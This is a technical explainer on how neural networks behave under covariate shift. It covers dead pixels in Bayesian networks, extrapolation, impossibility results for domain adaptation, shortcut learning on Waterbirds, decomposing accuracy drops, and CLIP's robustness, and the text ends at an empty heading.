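Ge and colleagues' bound on the target error is infinite if the target inputs vary in a direction in which the source inputs don't. Real networks often perform far better than that, because training tends to leave them with small weights in such directions. Small weights are the right choice only if the new variation is unrelated to the label, and it's impossible to tell from source data whether it is.

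### A pixel that was always black

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Many pixels near the border are 0 in every training image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) calls these dead pixels and works out what happens to the weights attached to them.

A unit in the first hidden layer computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

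and passes z through a ReLU. If pixel k is dead, the product wₖxₖ is zero for every training picture, whatever wₖ is. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on wₖ, and its gradient with respect to wₖ is zero. The final value of wₖ then depends only on the training method:

- Without a penalty, wₖ stays at its random initial value.
- With an L2 penalty, each training step multiplies wₖ by a number slightly below 1. If that number is 0.999, 37% of the initial weight remains after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000.
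- In a Bayesian neural network, wₖ keeps its full initial uncertainty.

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the training labels given the weights yields the posterior, up to a constant factor. The network averages its predictions over many sets of weights drawn from the posterior. Since the training labels are equally probable for every value of wₖ, the posterior for wₖ is the same as the prior if the prior treats wₖ as independent of the other weights. Standard training with an L2 penalty instead looks for the single most probable set of weights given the training labels and a Gaussian prior, so it sets wₖ to zero, where that prior peaks.

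The difference matters when the border contains noise. Suppose there are 100 dead pixels, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The dead pixels then add a random amount to z in each sampled network, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3, but add nothing in the penalised network.

In a linear model these random amounts would cancel in the average, because positive and negative weights are equally likely. The averaged prediction would equal the penalised one, and only the stated uncertainty would grow. A ReLU prevents this cancelling. If z would be 1 without the noise, the noise raises the unit's average output from 1 to 1.76, and if z would be −1, from 0 to 0.76. Later layers then receive signals unlike any in training. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if a dead pixel becomes bright enough, a typical sampled network's answer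 no longer depends on the rest of the picture.

### Pixels that always change together

Few datasets have many dead pixels, but the argument also applies to combinations of pixels. Suppose two pixels are always equal in training. The data determine only the sum of their weights, s = w₁ + w₂. The L2 penalty is smallest when both weights are s/2, so the penalised network responds to the average of the two pixels and not their difference. In the Bayesian network, w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior spread, so any difference between the pixels in the target data adds noise to the predictions.

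The same holds whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant in training. To find such sums, Izmailov and colleagues computed the principal components of the MNIST pictures, which are directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Along the components with almost no variance, the Bayesian network's weights were distributed almost exactly as in the prior, while the weights from standard training were close to zero.

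Standard training fully protects against changes in a previously constant input only if the constant was zero. For a pixel that was always 1, the data determine only the sum of its weight and the bias b, and a penalty on both splits that sum equally between them. Turning the pixel off then changes z by half the sum. Subtracting each pixel's training average from the inputs avoids this because it makes every constant pixel zero.

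Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position, so no weight is tied to a particular border pixel. Only the dependencies within small patches, such as 5 by 5 pixels, matter. Moving a digit sideways hardly changes which patches occur, and convolutional Bayesian networks withstand this shift well. Random noise, however, produces patches that never occurred in training.

### Tests on damaged digits

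Exact Bayesian averaging is impossible for neural networks, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, approximates it closely. Izmailov and colleagues used it on small networks and compared the results with standard training and with ensembles of ten separately trained networks. The table gives accuracy in percent for a fully connected network on MNIST. "Mean-field" is a Bayesian approximation that needs less compute because it treats all weights as independent in the posterior.

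| Test pictures | Standard training | Mean-field | Full Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Random noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

Full Bayesian averaging is about as accurate as standard training on unaltered digits but 27 points less accurate on noisy ones. On noisy digits, the accuracy of the mean-field approximation falls between the two, as the theory predicts. The approximation can't represent a posterior in which only the difference between two weights is uncertain, so pixels that always change together harm its accuracy less, although dead pixels still affect it fully.

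The ensemble of convolutional networks kept more than 90% accuracy under changed brightness or fog, while one version of the convolutional Bayesian network did no better than guessing. On photographs of house numbers, the convolutional Bayesian networks were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than either alternative. Ensembles avoid the problem because they average networks that each have small weights in the unused directions.

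These comparisons mix noise in new directions with noise in familiar ones. A cleaner test added noise to MNIST images only along the 50 directions with the least variance in the training data. Standard training was very robust to this noise, but Bayesian averaging was not. When the noise lay along the 50 directions with the most variance, the two were about equally robust. Small weights therefore don't protect against noise in directions that the network uses.

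Izmailov and others had earlier found a similar gap in a larger network. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 pictures, a Bayesian ResNet-20 had 44% accuracy and a normally trained one had 69%, although the Bayesian network was more than five points better on clean pictures. Unused directions are a plausible explanation for this gap, but this is unproven because the direct tests of the mechanism used smaller networks.

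A small training set has many directions along which its inputs happen not to vary. With 50 training digits, standard training reached 66.4% accuracy on ordinary test digits, and Bayesian averaging reached 53.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

### Small initial weights and a better prior

Standard training did reasonably well on damaged digits even without an L2 penalty. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of starting with small random weights, since weights that training never changes then stay small. They tested this without the penalty by drawing the initial weights uniformly between −b and b, with b ranging from 0.001 to 1. Smaller initial weights gave higher accuracy on most kinds of damage. So the robustness comes from how the weights are initialized, and a designer could accidentally lose it by starting with larger ones.

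Bayesian networks can get the same protection from a different prior. The proposed prior, called EmpCov, gives the first-layer weights a variance of

α · (variance of the training inputs in that direction) + ε

along each principal component, where α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. Directions that never varied in training then get weights close to zero. With a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. For CIFAR-10 it made the Bayesian network competitive with the ensemble on many kinds of damage, though not on changed contrast.

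EmpCov helped little with fog and brightness changes on MNIST, both of which raise or lower the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. If that change is negative and large enough, the ReLU outputs zero everywhere. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, greatly improved accuracy on both.

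### When the new direction matters

Variation in MNIST's border pixels doesn't affect the label, so their correct weight is zero. Suppose instead that an input that is constant in training has true weight β and variance v in the target distribution. A linear model that gives it zero weight has an extra squared error of β²v, while a weight drawn at random from a prior with variance α² has an average extra error of (α² + β²)v. Zero is the better guess in both cases, but its error is still large when β is large.

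For example, suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and x₂ is always zero in the source. A penalised linear model learns y = 2x₁ and makes no errors there. If x₂ has a variance of 1 in the target, the model's average squared error is 9, and more source data wouldn't reduce it. A Bayesian linear model would make the same average prediction, but its uncertainty would grow with x₂, which could help the user spot unreliable predictions.

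*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) describes an experiment in which networks had to learn a linear function. In one version, the researchers held one input constant during training, and the networks' errors were higher when that input varied in the test.

In grey photographs stored with red, green and blue values, the three values are equal at every pixel. A network trained on them with an L2 penalty responds to overall brightness and not to colour. This helps if the target photographs merely have a tint, but it hurts if the task is to tell lemons from limes, because colour is then the most informative part of the picture.

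EmpCov assumes more broadly that directions with little variance in the source data should get little weight. Izmailov and colleagues give a case where this could fail, in which digits are written on many different wallpapers. The wallpaper could vary much more than the digits, so the prior would allow large weights for the wallpaper and restrict the weights needed to recognize the digits.

### Far outside the training range

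An input can also fall outside the source's support by going further in a familiar direction, as when a model trained on small numbers receives large ones. A ReLU network's output is a linear function of its input as long as no unit switches between outputting zero and passing on what it receives. Along a ray from the origin, a finite network's units switch only a finite number of times, so the output follows a straight line after the last switch. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that trained networks approach such lines quickly.

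Suppose a network has learned to square numbers between −1 and 1. The square function has a slope of 2 at 1, so if the network continues with that slope, it outputs about 5 for an input of 3 instead of 9. The paper proves that networks can learn a linear function everywhere, but only if the training inputs cover every direction.

Classification is more robust, because the prediction depends only on which class has the highest score. Suppose the distance along some ray is t, the score for "hen" is 2 + t, and the score for "dog" is 1.5t. The network predicts "hen" until t reaches 4 and "dog" after that. It stays accurate if the true label doesn't change along the ray and the class with the highest score at the edge of the training data also has the score that rises fastest. Its confidence doesn't indicate whether it is right, because far along the ray the gap between the scores keeps growing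 whether the prediction is right or wrong, and a large gap gives the predicted class a probability close to 100%.

### Drifting towards a constant

For many realistic shifts, confidence falls instead. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often approach a constant close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with the usual logistic loss, that best prediction is the share of each class in the training data, such as 10% for each of ten equally common classes. For squared error, it is the average label.

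The researchers tested this on eight datasets, with shifts including blur, sketches of objects and skin photographs from other countries. The more easily a simple model could distinguish source inputs from target inputs, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant.

The text dataset, which consisted of product reviews, provides weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the target reviews that a model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident about inputs they get wrong, so this selection alone could have moved predictions towards the constant.

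They explain this by extending the dead-pixel argument to every layer. A trained layer's weights are large only in the few directions that its training inputs used. An unfamiliar input produces signals that lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. Little of the signal remains by the last layers, and the biases, which don't depend on the input, determine most of the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant.

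A network's output can grow linearly under one kind of change to its input and drift towards a constant under another. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10. The drift occurs with inputs such as blurred photographs and sketches, whose pixel values are of ordinary size but whose patterns differ from those in the training pictures.

The drift doesn't lower accuracy immediately. Suppose a classifier adds a signal of 4 in favour of "cat" to a bias of −0.5, and predicts "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The total is 3.5, which gives "cat" a probability of 97%. If the shift reduces the signal to 1, the total is 0.5 and the probability falls to 62%, but the prediction is still "cat". If the shift reduces the signal to 0.4, the total is −0.1 and the prediction changes to "dog". Once the output has drifted all the way to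 the constant, a classifier for ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time. The drift therefore makes errors less confident, but it can't explain why a network stays accurate.

Falling back on a constant prediction is still useful if that prediction leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining. As the shift grew, these networks declined more often, and they received more reward than ordinary classifiers did. The comparison favors these networks because the ordinary classifiers could not decline. A user could have let them decline whenever their highest probability was below 80%, where the expected reward for answering is negative.

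Predictions moved away from the constant in two of Kang and colleagues' tests. One used adversarial digits, which produced stronger signals than normal digits. In the other, a network estimated people's ages from photographs with random bright and dark specks. It gave higher ages as the specks increased, possibly because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. The experiments used ResNets, VGG-style networks and DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

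### What source data cannot decide

Source data don't determine the label rule outside the source's support, which limits what any learning method can guarantee. Suppose the source and target have no inputs in common, and two label rules agree on every source input but give opposite labels to every target input. Without target labels, a learner must choose the same classifier under either rule. If that classifier's target error is 20% under one rule, it is 80% under the other. No method can guarantee an error below 50% under both rules, even though each satisfies the definition of covariate shift.

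Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that people use to rule out such cases:

- The source and target inputs have similar distributions.
- Some classifier in the model class has a low error on both.
- The label rule is the same in both.

They prove that the shared label rule does not guarantee success if either of the other two assumptions is missing. In the example above, a model class that includes both rules satisfies the second assumption but not the first.

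The second assumption can also fail alone. Let the source inputs be the even numbers from 2 to 1,000 and the target inputs the odd numbers from 1 to 999. Even numbers are positive if they are above 500, odd numbers are positive if they are below 500, and all others are negative. The model can only pick a threshold and predict "positive" for every number above it. For any threshold, the shares of source and target inputs above it differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, so this model class can barely distinguish the two distributions. Yet a threshold of 500 classifies every source input correctly and every target input incorrectly.

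Importance weighting doesn't remove the difficulty. Ben-David and colleagues show that for some pairs of tasks with indistinguishable inputs, reweighting greatly improves the result for one task and badly harms it for the other.

Even shared support may not help in practice. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, prove that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if a small model class contains a perfect classifier for the target. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, a random half of them positive. The source produces all of them equally often, while the target produces either only the positive ones or only the negative ones. No density ratio exceeds 2, and a classifier that always gives the same answer could be perfect on the target. To find out which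 answer is right, the learner needs a target input that also appears among its labelled source examples. With n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target inputs, the expected number of matches is nm/1,000,000, which is 0.01 for 100 of each and 1 for 1,000 of each. Ten labelled examples and 100,000 unlabelled ones also give an expected 1 match, which illustrates another result in the paper, that most of the examples can be unlabelled.

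This example is hard because the labels follow no pattern. Methods that succeed on new inputs all assume some pattern, and each assumes a different one.

| Method | What it assumes about the new inputs |
|---|---|
| Linear regression far from the source's centre | The true rule is linear there too |
| Nearest neighbours | Inputs close to each other have similar labels |
| Small weights in unused directions | Variation in those directions doesn't affect the label |
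| EmpCov prior | Directions that varied little in the source matter little |
| ReLU classifier far along a ray | The class with the steepest score is the right one |
| Classifier drifting towards a constant | The remaining signal still favours the right class |

Knowledge of the task can support these assumptions, such as knowing that the border of a picture is unrelated to the digit in the picture. Labelled target data can test the assumptions directly. In the example with two opposite rules, one labelled target input would identify the right rule.

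## Networks that rely on shortcuts

A network can learn the wrong rule even when its training data contain everything needed to learn the right one. It may, for example, recognise animals by the backgrounds they usually appear against. Such a background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. A covariate shift that changes the backgrounds can then make the network fail, even though the correct label for each photograph stays the same.

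To see how, let z be the part of the input x that the network keeps, such as the output of its last hidden layer. Many inputs can produce the same z, and the label rule for z is an average over them:

P(y|z) = Σ P(y|x) · P(x|z),

where the sum runs over the inputs that produce z. Covariate shift leaves P(y|x) alone but can change P(x|z), the mix of inputs behind a given z. So the label rule can stay fixed for the full input and still change for the features the network uses.

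### Cows on sand

Suppose a network must tell cows from camels, which are equally common. The animal's shape determines the label, but the network identifies the shape correctly only 85% of the time. In the source, 95% of the animals stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. Assume misidentified shapes and unusual backgrounds occur independently.

A clue that is right with probability p has log-odds of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for the background and 1.73 for the shape. The best way to combine the two clues is to add their log-odds when they agree and subtract them when they disagree. The background has the larger log-odds, so the network follows it whenever the clues disagree and is right 95% of the time.

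If each animal appears equally often on grass and on sand in the target, the network's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape alone would still give 85%. Among photographs with a grass background in which the network identifies the shape as a camel's, 77% show cows in the source, but only 15% do in the target.

The accuracy of a network that follows the background equals the share of animals on their usual background. Shape is the better single feature when that share is below 85%. With these two features fixed, term 2 of the earlier split accounts for 15 points of the 50% target error and term 3 for the other 35, as when a limited model's ideal classifier changes.

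A small difference in how accurately a network recognizes shapes may decide whether its accuracy drops under the shift. If it recognized shapes correctly 94% of the time, it would still classify by background, and its target accuracy would be 50%. At 96%, it would classify by shape and lose no accuracy. Real networks don't switch this abruptly, because some shapes are clearer than others, and a very clear camel shape can outweigh a grass background.

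### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Changing the mix of birds and backgrounds is close to a pure covariate shift, since the background doesn't affect which bird a picture shows.

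They also used photographs of celebrities and pairs of sentences. For each task, they fine-tuned a pretrained network and measured its accuracy on each combination of label and shortcut. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Task | Shortcut | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3 | 60.0 |
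| Blond or dark hair | Whether the person is a man or a woman | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Negation words such as "never" | 82.5 | 65.7 |

The networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples even in the worst groups. On Waterbirds, the network had therefore learned the 56 exceptions in its training set, which showed waterbirds on land, without learning enough about waterbirds to recognise new ones there.

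The networks fitted nearly every training example, so group DRO, one of the reweighting methods that Zhai and colleagues analysed, had little training error left to correct. It still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but gained less than a percentage point on the sentence task and nothing on hair colour. It did better on both image tasks when a strong L2 penalty or early stopping kept the networks from fitting every example. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on hair colour.

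With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit every training example and fit the common groups rather than the rare one. A penalty that protects a network from noise in unused directions can therefore make it depend more on a shortcut.

Group DRO also needs group labels and training examples that break the pattern. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) compares training on Waterbirds with and without the two rare groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4% for ordinary training and from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO. Without these groups, bird shape and background predict the training labels equally well.

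Researchers can supply knowledge that the training data lacks. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% worst-group accuracy even when no examples in the training or validation data break the shortcut. The method first uses synthetic pictures to make a network's features insensitive to backgrounds, which builds in the assumption that backgrounds don't matter.

Making networks larger doesn't reliably stop them from relying on shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models trained on images and text. Model size correlated with overall performance (0.68) but not with bias when several shortcuts were present (0.05). When only size varied, the larger models scored 2.6% higher on ImageNet but 4.2% lower on the worst group of UrbanCars, a test in which both the background and nearby objects can act as shortcuts.

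### Why training prefers the easier feature

A background often fills most of a picture with a colour or texture that a network can detect easily. To recognise an animal's shape, the network has to combine many details that vary with the animal's pose. The network therefore tends to learn the background first, after which training puts much less pressure on it to learn the shape. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives this explanation, drawing on earlier work.

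With the usual logistic loss, the gradient of each training example's loss with respect to the network's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. At the start of training on the cow and camel photographs, p is 50%, so the magnitude is 0.5 for every photograph. If the network then learns the background and gives it log-odds of 2.94, p rises to about 95% for photographs whose background matches the label, and the magnitude for those photographs falls to about 0.05.

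- Photographs with the usual background now have p = 0.95. They make up 95% of the data, so they contribute 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to the average push.
- Photographs with an unusual background have p = 0.05. They make up 5% of the data and contribute 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

These two pushes cancel for the background's weight, so it stops growing. For the shape's weight they add up to 0.095, less than a fifth of the original 0.5. Half of that 0.095 comes from the few unusual photographs, and a large network can memorise those one by one, which removes their half of the push.

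The more exceptions there are to a shortcut, the harder they are to memorise. Li and colleagues simulated a task in which one feature separates the classes almost perfectly and a shortcut is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression still gave the shortcut considerable weight until it had thousands of training examples.

Li and colleagues also tracked gradients, which measure how strongly each example changes the parameters, in a network learning to recognise toxic online comments. The gradients from comments that fitted the shortcut soon vanished, while those from the exceptions started high and then decayed. This fits the explanation, but gradients shrink in any network that fits its training data, so the result doesn't prove that the shortcut was the cause.

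### Classifiers that model the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns P(y|x) directly and can stop improving once a shortcut predicts the label well. A generative classifier learns P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each label, and picks the label with the highest P(x|y) · P(y). To model photographs of camels, it has to learn what both camels and sand look like.

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They added noise to an image, had the model predict that noise given each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they put a label before a comment and measured how well a language model predicted the comment's words.

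They trained every model from scratch and tuned it without information about the groups. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on familiar data and then under shift. The shifted data are the worst group for birds, hair colour and comments; a new hospital for tumour tissue; and the worst region in later years for satellite pictures.

| Task | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, under shift | Generative, familiar | Generative, under shift |
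|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| Hair colour | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Tumour tissue | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite pictures | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better under shift on all five tasks, and size doesn't seem to be the reason. The generative image models were much larger than the ordinary networks, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, and the generative text model was smaller than the ordinary one. Learning to predict text didn't explain the gain either. When Li and colleagues trained a text network to predict both the words and the label, without conditioning the words on the label, its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%. The same kind of network scored 35.7% with ordinary training and 61.4% as a generative classifier.

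The advantage has exceptions. On toxic comments, the generative classifier lost almost 11 points on familiar data. On hair colour, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of each class came within half a point of the generative classifier on the worst group and was more accurate on familiar data. On Waterbirds and satellite pictures, the generative classifiers lay on the same trend line as the ordinary ones, so they had no effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' sense. They are also slow, because they evaluate each input under every possible label.

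Modelling the whole input also does not remove a shortcut by itself. By Bayes' rule, a perfect model of P(x|y) gives exactly the source's P(y|x). If a generative classifier could identify shapes correctly only 85% of the time, it would still do best on the source by following the background. It has an advantage only if it learns to identify shapes better or weighs the features better from limited data.

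The simulations by Li and colleagues fit this view. In one, the reliable feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 0.15. A typical value gives log-odds of about 89 in favour of the right label, while a shortcut that is right 90% of the time gives only 2.2. A simple generative classifier barely used the shortcut after as few as 16 examples. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the reliable feature's log-odds fell to about 5.6, and the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

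### What a safe representation has to keep

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, worked out when features are good enough that a shortcut can't do any harm. They imagine a learner that knows the source distribution exactly and chooses any predictor with the lowest possible source risk. If several predictors tie, they count the one that does worst on the target. They assume that the best prediction for each input is the same in source and target, and that every best prediction occurs in both. Under these assumptions, a representation guarantees the lowest possible target risk exactly when it meets two conditions:

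1. Some predictor that uses only the representation is as good as possible on the source and the target at once.
2. The representation has the same support in both.

Suppose that all cows in the source data stand on grass and all camels on sand, while the target data includes both animals on both backgrounds. Suppose also that the network can recognize shapes perfectly.

| What the representation keeps | Keeps what both domains need | Same support |
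|---|---|---|
| Background only | No | Yes |
| Shape and background | Yes | No, the source has no cows on sand |
| Shape only | Yes | Yes |

When the inputs include both shape and background, a predictor that relies on the background makes no errors on the source data, so training may select it. Removing the background from the inputs rules out that predictor.

If the source included even a few animals on unusual backgrounds, shape and background together would meet both conditions. But the theorem assumes exact knowledge of the source, whereas the Waterbirds training set had only 56 waterbirds on land, which the network could memorise. A particular network also may not need conditions this strict. They ensure that every predictor that is optimal on the source works on the target, but training might happen to choose a good predictor even without them.

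The learner can't find such a representation from source data alone. Ruan and colleagues compare representations with a constant one, which keeps no information about the input. They prove that any representation that does better than the constant on a target outside the source's support does worse than it on many other targets. They propose supplying the missing knowledge through text descriptions, since people describe a photograph and a sketch of a dog in similar words. They suggest that this helps explain CLIP's robustness.

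### When the label rule really has changed

When a network relies on a shortcut, the full input still contains what is needed to find the right label, so a better network can fix the problem. It can't if the label has changed its meaning, or if the change depends on something nobody recorded, like asbestos exposure in the smoking example. It would therefore be useful to know how much of a drop in accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed label rule.

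To divide a drop in this way, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution of inputs, whose density is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only where source and target are both likely to produce x. The part of the drop due to a changed label rule is the model's loss under the target's rule minus its loss under the source's rule, averaged over this shared distribution. The rest comes from moving from source inputs to shared inputs, and from shared inputs to target inputs. The method needs some labelled target data.

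The formulas can also use the network's features in place of x, which can change the answer completely. In the cows and camels example, where accuracy falls by 45 points, the formulas divide the drop as follows.

| Cause of the drop | Using the full photograph | Using the network's two features |
|---|---|---|
| From source inputs to shared inputs | 7.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Changed label rule | 0 points | 28.6 points |
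| From shared inputs to target inputs | 37.8 points | 13.8 points |

Both columns describe the same network and the same photographs. A large label-rule part in the right-hand column means that the features predict the label differently in the two places, which can happen even if nothing about cows has changed.

Cai and colleagues found a real case of this in satellite images of land use, where the target images were newer and came from a different mix of regions. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that tries to learn features with the same distribution in source and target. DANN reduced the loss due to changes in the feature distribution, but increased the loss due to changes in how those features relate to the labels. Overall, it did no better on the target than ordinary training. Matching distributions can thus satisfy Ruan and colleagues' second condition while violating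 the first.

In tabular data, the rule linking inputs to labels commonly changes because columns are missing. Cai and colleagues ran three tests on census data, using a random forest that predicts whether a person has a job. In each test they knew what had caused the drop in performance, so they could check whether the method pointed to a suitable remedy.

| Problem with the source data | Main cause according to the method | Remedy | Target accuracy before and after |
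|---|---|---|---|
| No record of education, which differs between West Virginia and Maryland | Changed label rule | Add education to the inputs | 61% to 70% |
| Nobody older than 25 | Inputs rare or absent in the source | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Changed inputs, many of them present in the source | Reweight the data | 69% to 80% |

In the first test, the new model was still trained only on people in West Virginia, but with education among its inputs, the rule it learned worked about as well in Maryland. So even when the relationship between inputs and labels seems to change, the cause may be missing inputs, and adding columns can cost less than collecting a new labelled dataset.

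*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) applies a similar idea to 7,650 shifts between places in census data. The method turns each row into text, which a language model encodes, and can add a description of the place to stand in for missing variables. The paper also notes that when the relationship between inputs and labels changes, source data may provide little information about the target.

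Dividing the average performance drop among its causes can hide a group whose performance drops much more than that of others, such as waterbirds on land. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore first splits the drop into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed label rule, then searches for groups with a large drop and for the variables that could explain it. The user has to decide beforehand the smallest group and the smallest drop that matter.

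These comparisons run into trouble when source and target have few inputs in common. Chen and Xia get around this by pairing source inputs with target inputs, using optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest average distance. (They add a term that makes the pairing less rigid and therefore unique.) Their measure of covariate shift is the cost of this pairing. Their measure of label-rule shift is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs. They prove that

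|target error − source error| ≤ A · covariate shift + B · label-rule shift,

where A and B depend on how quickly the loss and the classifier's output can change. Both shifts can be estimated from labelled samples, even without any overlap.

However, this second measure can be above zero even when the label rule hasn't changed, although the bound still holds. Suppose every source input is 1, every target input is 2, and inputs above 1.5 are positive in both domains. The method has to pair 1 with 2, and their labels differ, so it counts a pure covariate shift as a change in the label rule.

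### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Users often have many target inputs but no labels for them. Comparing these inputs with source inputs can show that P(X) or the distribution of the network's features has changed, but it can't in general show whether P(Y|X) has changed.

*Explanation Shift* (2022) gives an example with two independent, identically distributed inputs. The label is 3x₁ + x₂ plus noise in the source and x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise in the target. The inputs have the same distribution in the source and target, and the labels have the same marginal distribution. But if each input has a variance of 1, a model that has learned the source rule perfectly has an extra squared error of 8 on the target. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), but only the test for P(X) works without target labels.

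In the case of the cows and camels, a user could still tell from unlabelled photographs that something was wrong by monitoring how often the network's reading of the shape conflicts with the background. This happens in 18.5% of source photographs and in 50% of target photographs, where backgrounds are random.

The disagreement rate alone wouldn't show which feature the network should follow. Suppose instead that the target photographs were so blurred that the network could only guess at the shape, while 95% of the animals still stood on their usual background. The disagreement would again be 50%, and all four combinations of shape reading and background would be equally common. But the network should now follow the background, whereas with random backgrounds it should follow the shape. Someone who looked at the photographs would notice the blur, but someone who had only the two features couldn't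 tell which case it was.

An extra assumption can make the unlabelled data sufficient. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, study cases where P(Y|X) changes but some other relation stays the same everywhere. In the animal example, suppose we know that the network still reads 85% of shapes correctly on every background. Let r be the share of grass photographs in which it reads the shape as a cow. This share mixes correct readings of cows with misread camels, so the true share of cows on grass is

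(r − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15).

The value of r is 0.815 in the source, which gives 95%, and 0.5 in the target, which gives 50%. The user therefore learns, without any target labels, that the background has become useless. Goddard and Xiang prove a general version, in which the fixed relation is the average of one variable given the label and some of the other inputs.

If the photographs were blurred, the same formula would also give 50%, although the true share would be 95%. A few target labels would reveal the mistake, because among photographs in which shape and background disagree, the shape gives the right label 85% of the time if the backgrounds are random but only 5% of the time if the photographs are blurred.

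## Broad training data, and what fine-tuning does to its benefit

A network may also do well on shifted inputs because it has already trained on inputs like them. A sketch of a dog is new to a network trained only on photographs, but a training set of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web probably includes many sketches, some of them of dogs. If that is why large networks stay accurate, their test results reflect what they trained on more than how well they would handle new kinds of input.

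### Learning from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best-known case, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture and dissimilar when it doesn't. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption has the list most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task.

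Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet and on seven natural distribution shifts. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes under these shifts as on ImageNet's test photographs. Zero-shot CLIP networks reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

Four of the shifted test sets come up repeatedly in later work, and all of them share classes with ImageNet:

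- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R has art, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ObjectNet has photographs of objects in unusual positions and against random backgrounds.
- ImageNet-A has photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) treats most such test sets as covariate shifts, since the pictures come from a new source but the labels keep their meaning. It suggests that ObjectNet may be more than a covariate shift, because its scenes are so cluttered that the rule for labeling them is hard to define. ImageNet-A contains pictures chosen because one kind of network misclassified them, so it makes that kind look worse than others.

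### Which ingredient mattered

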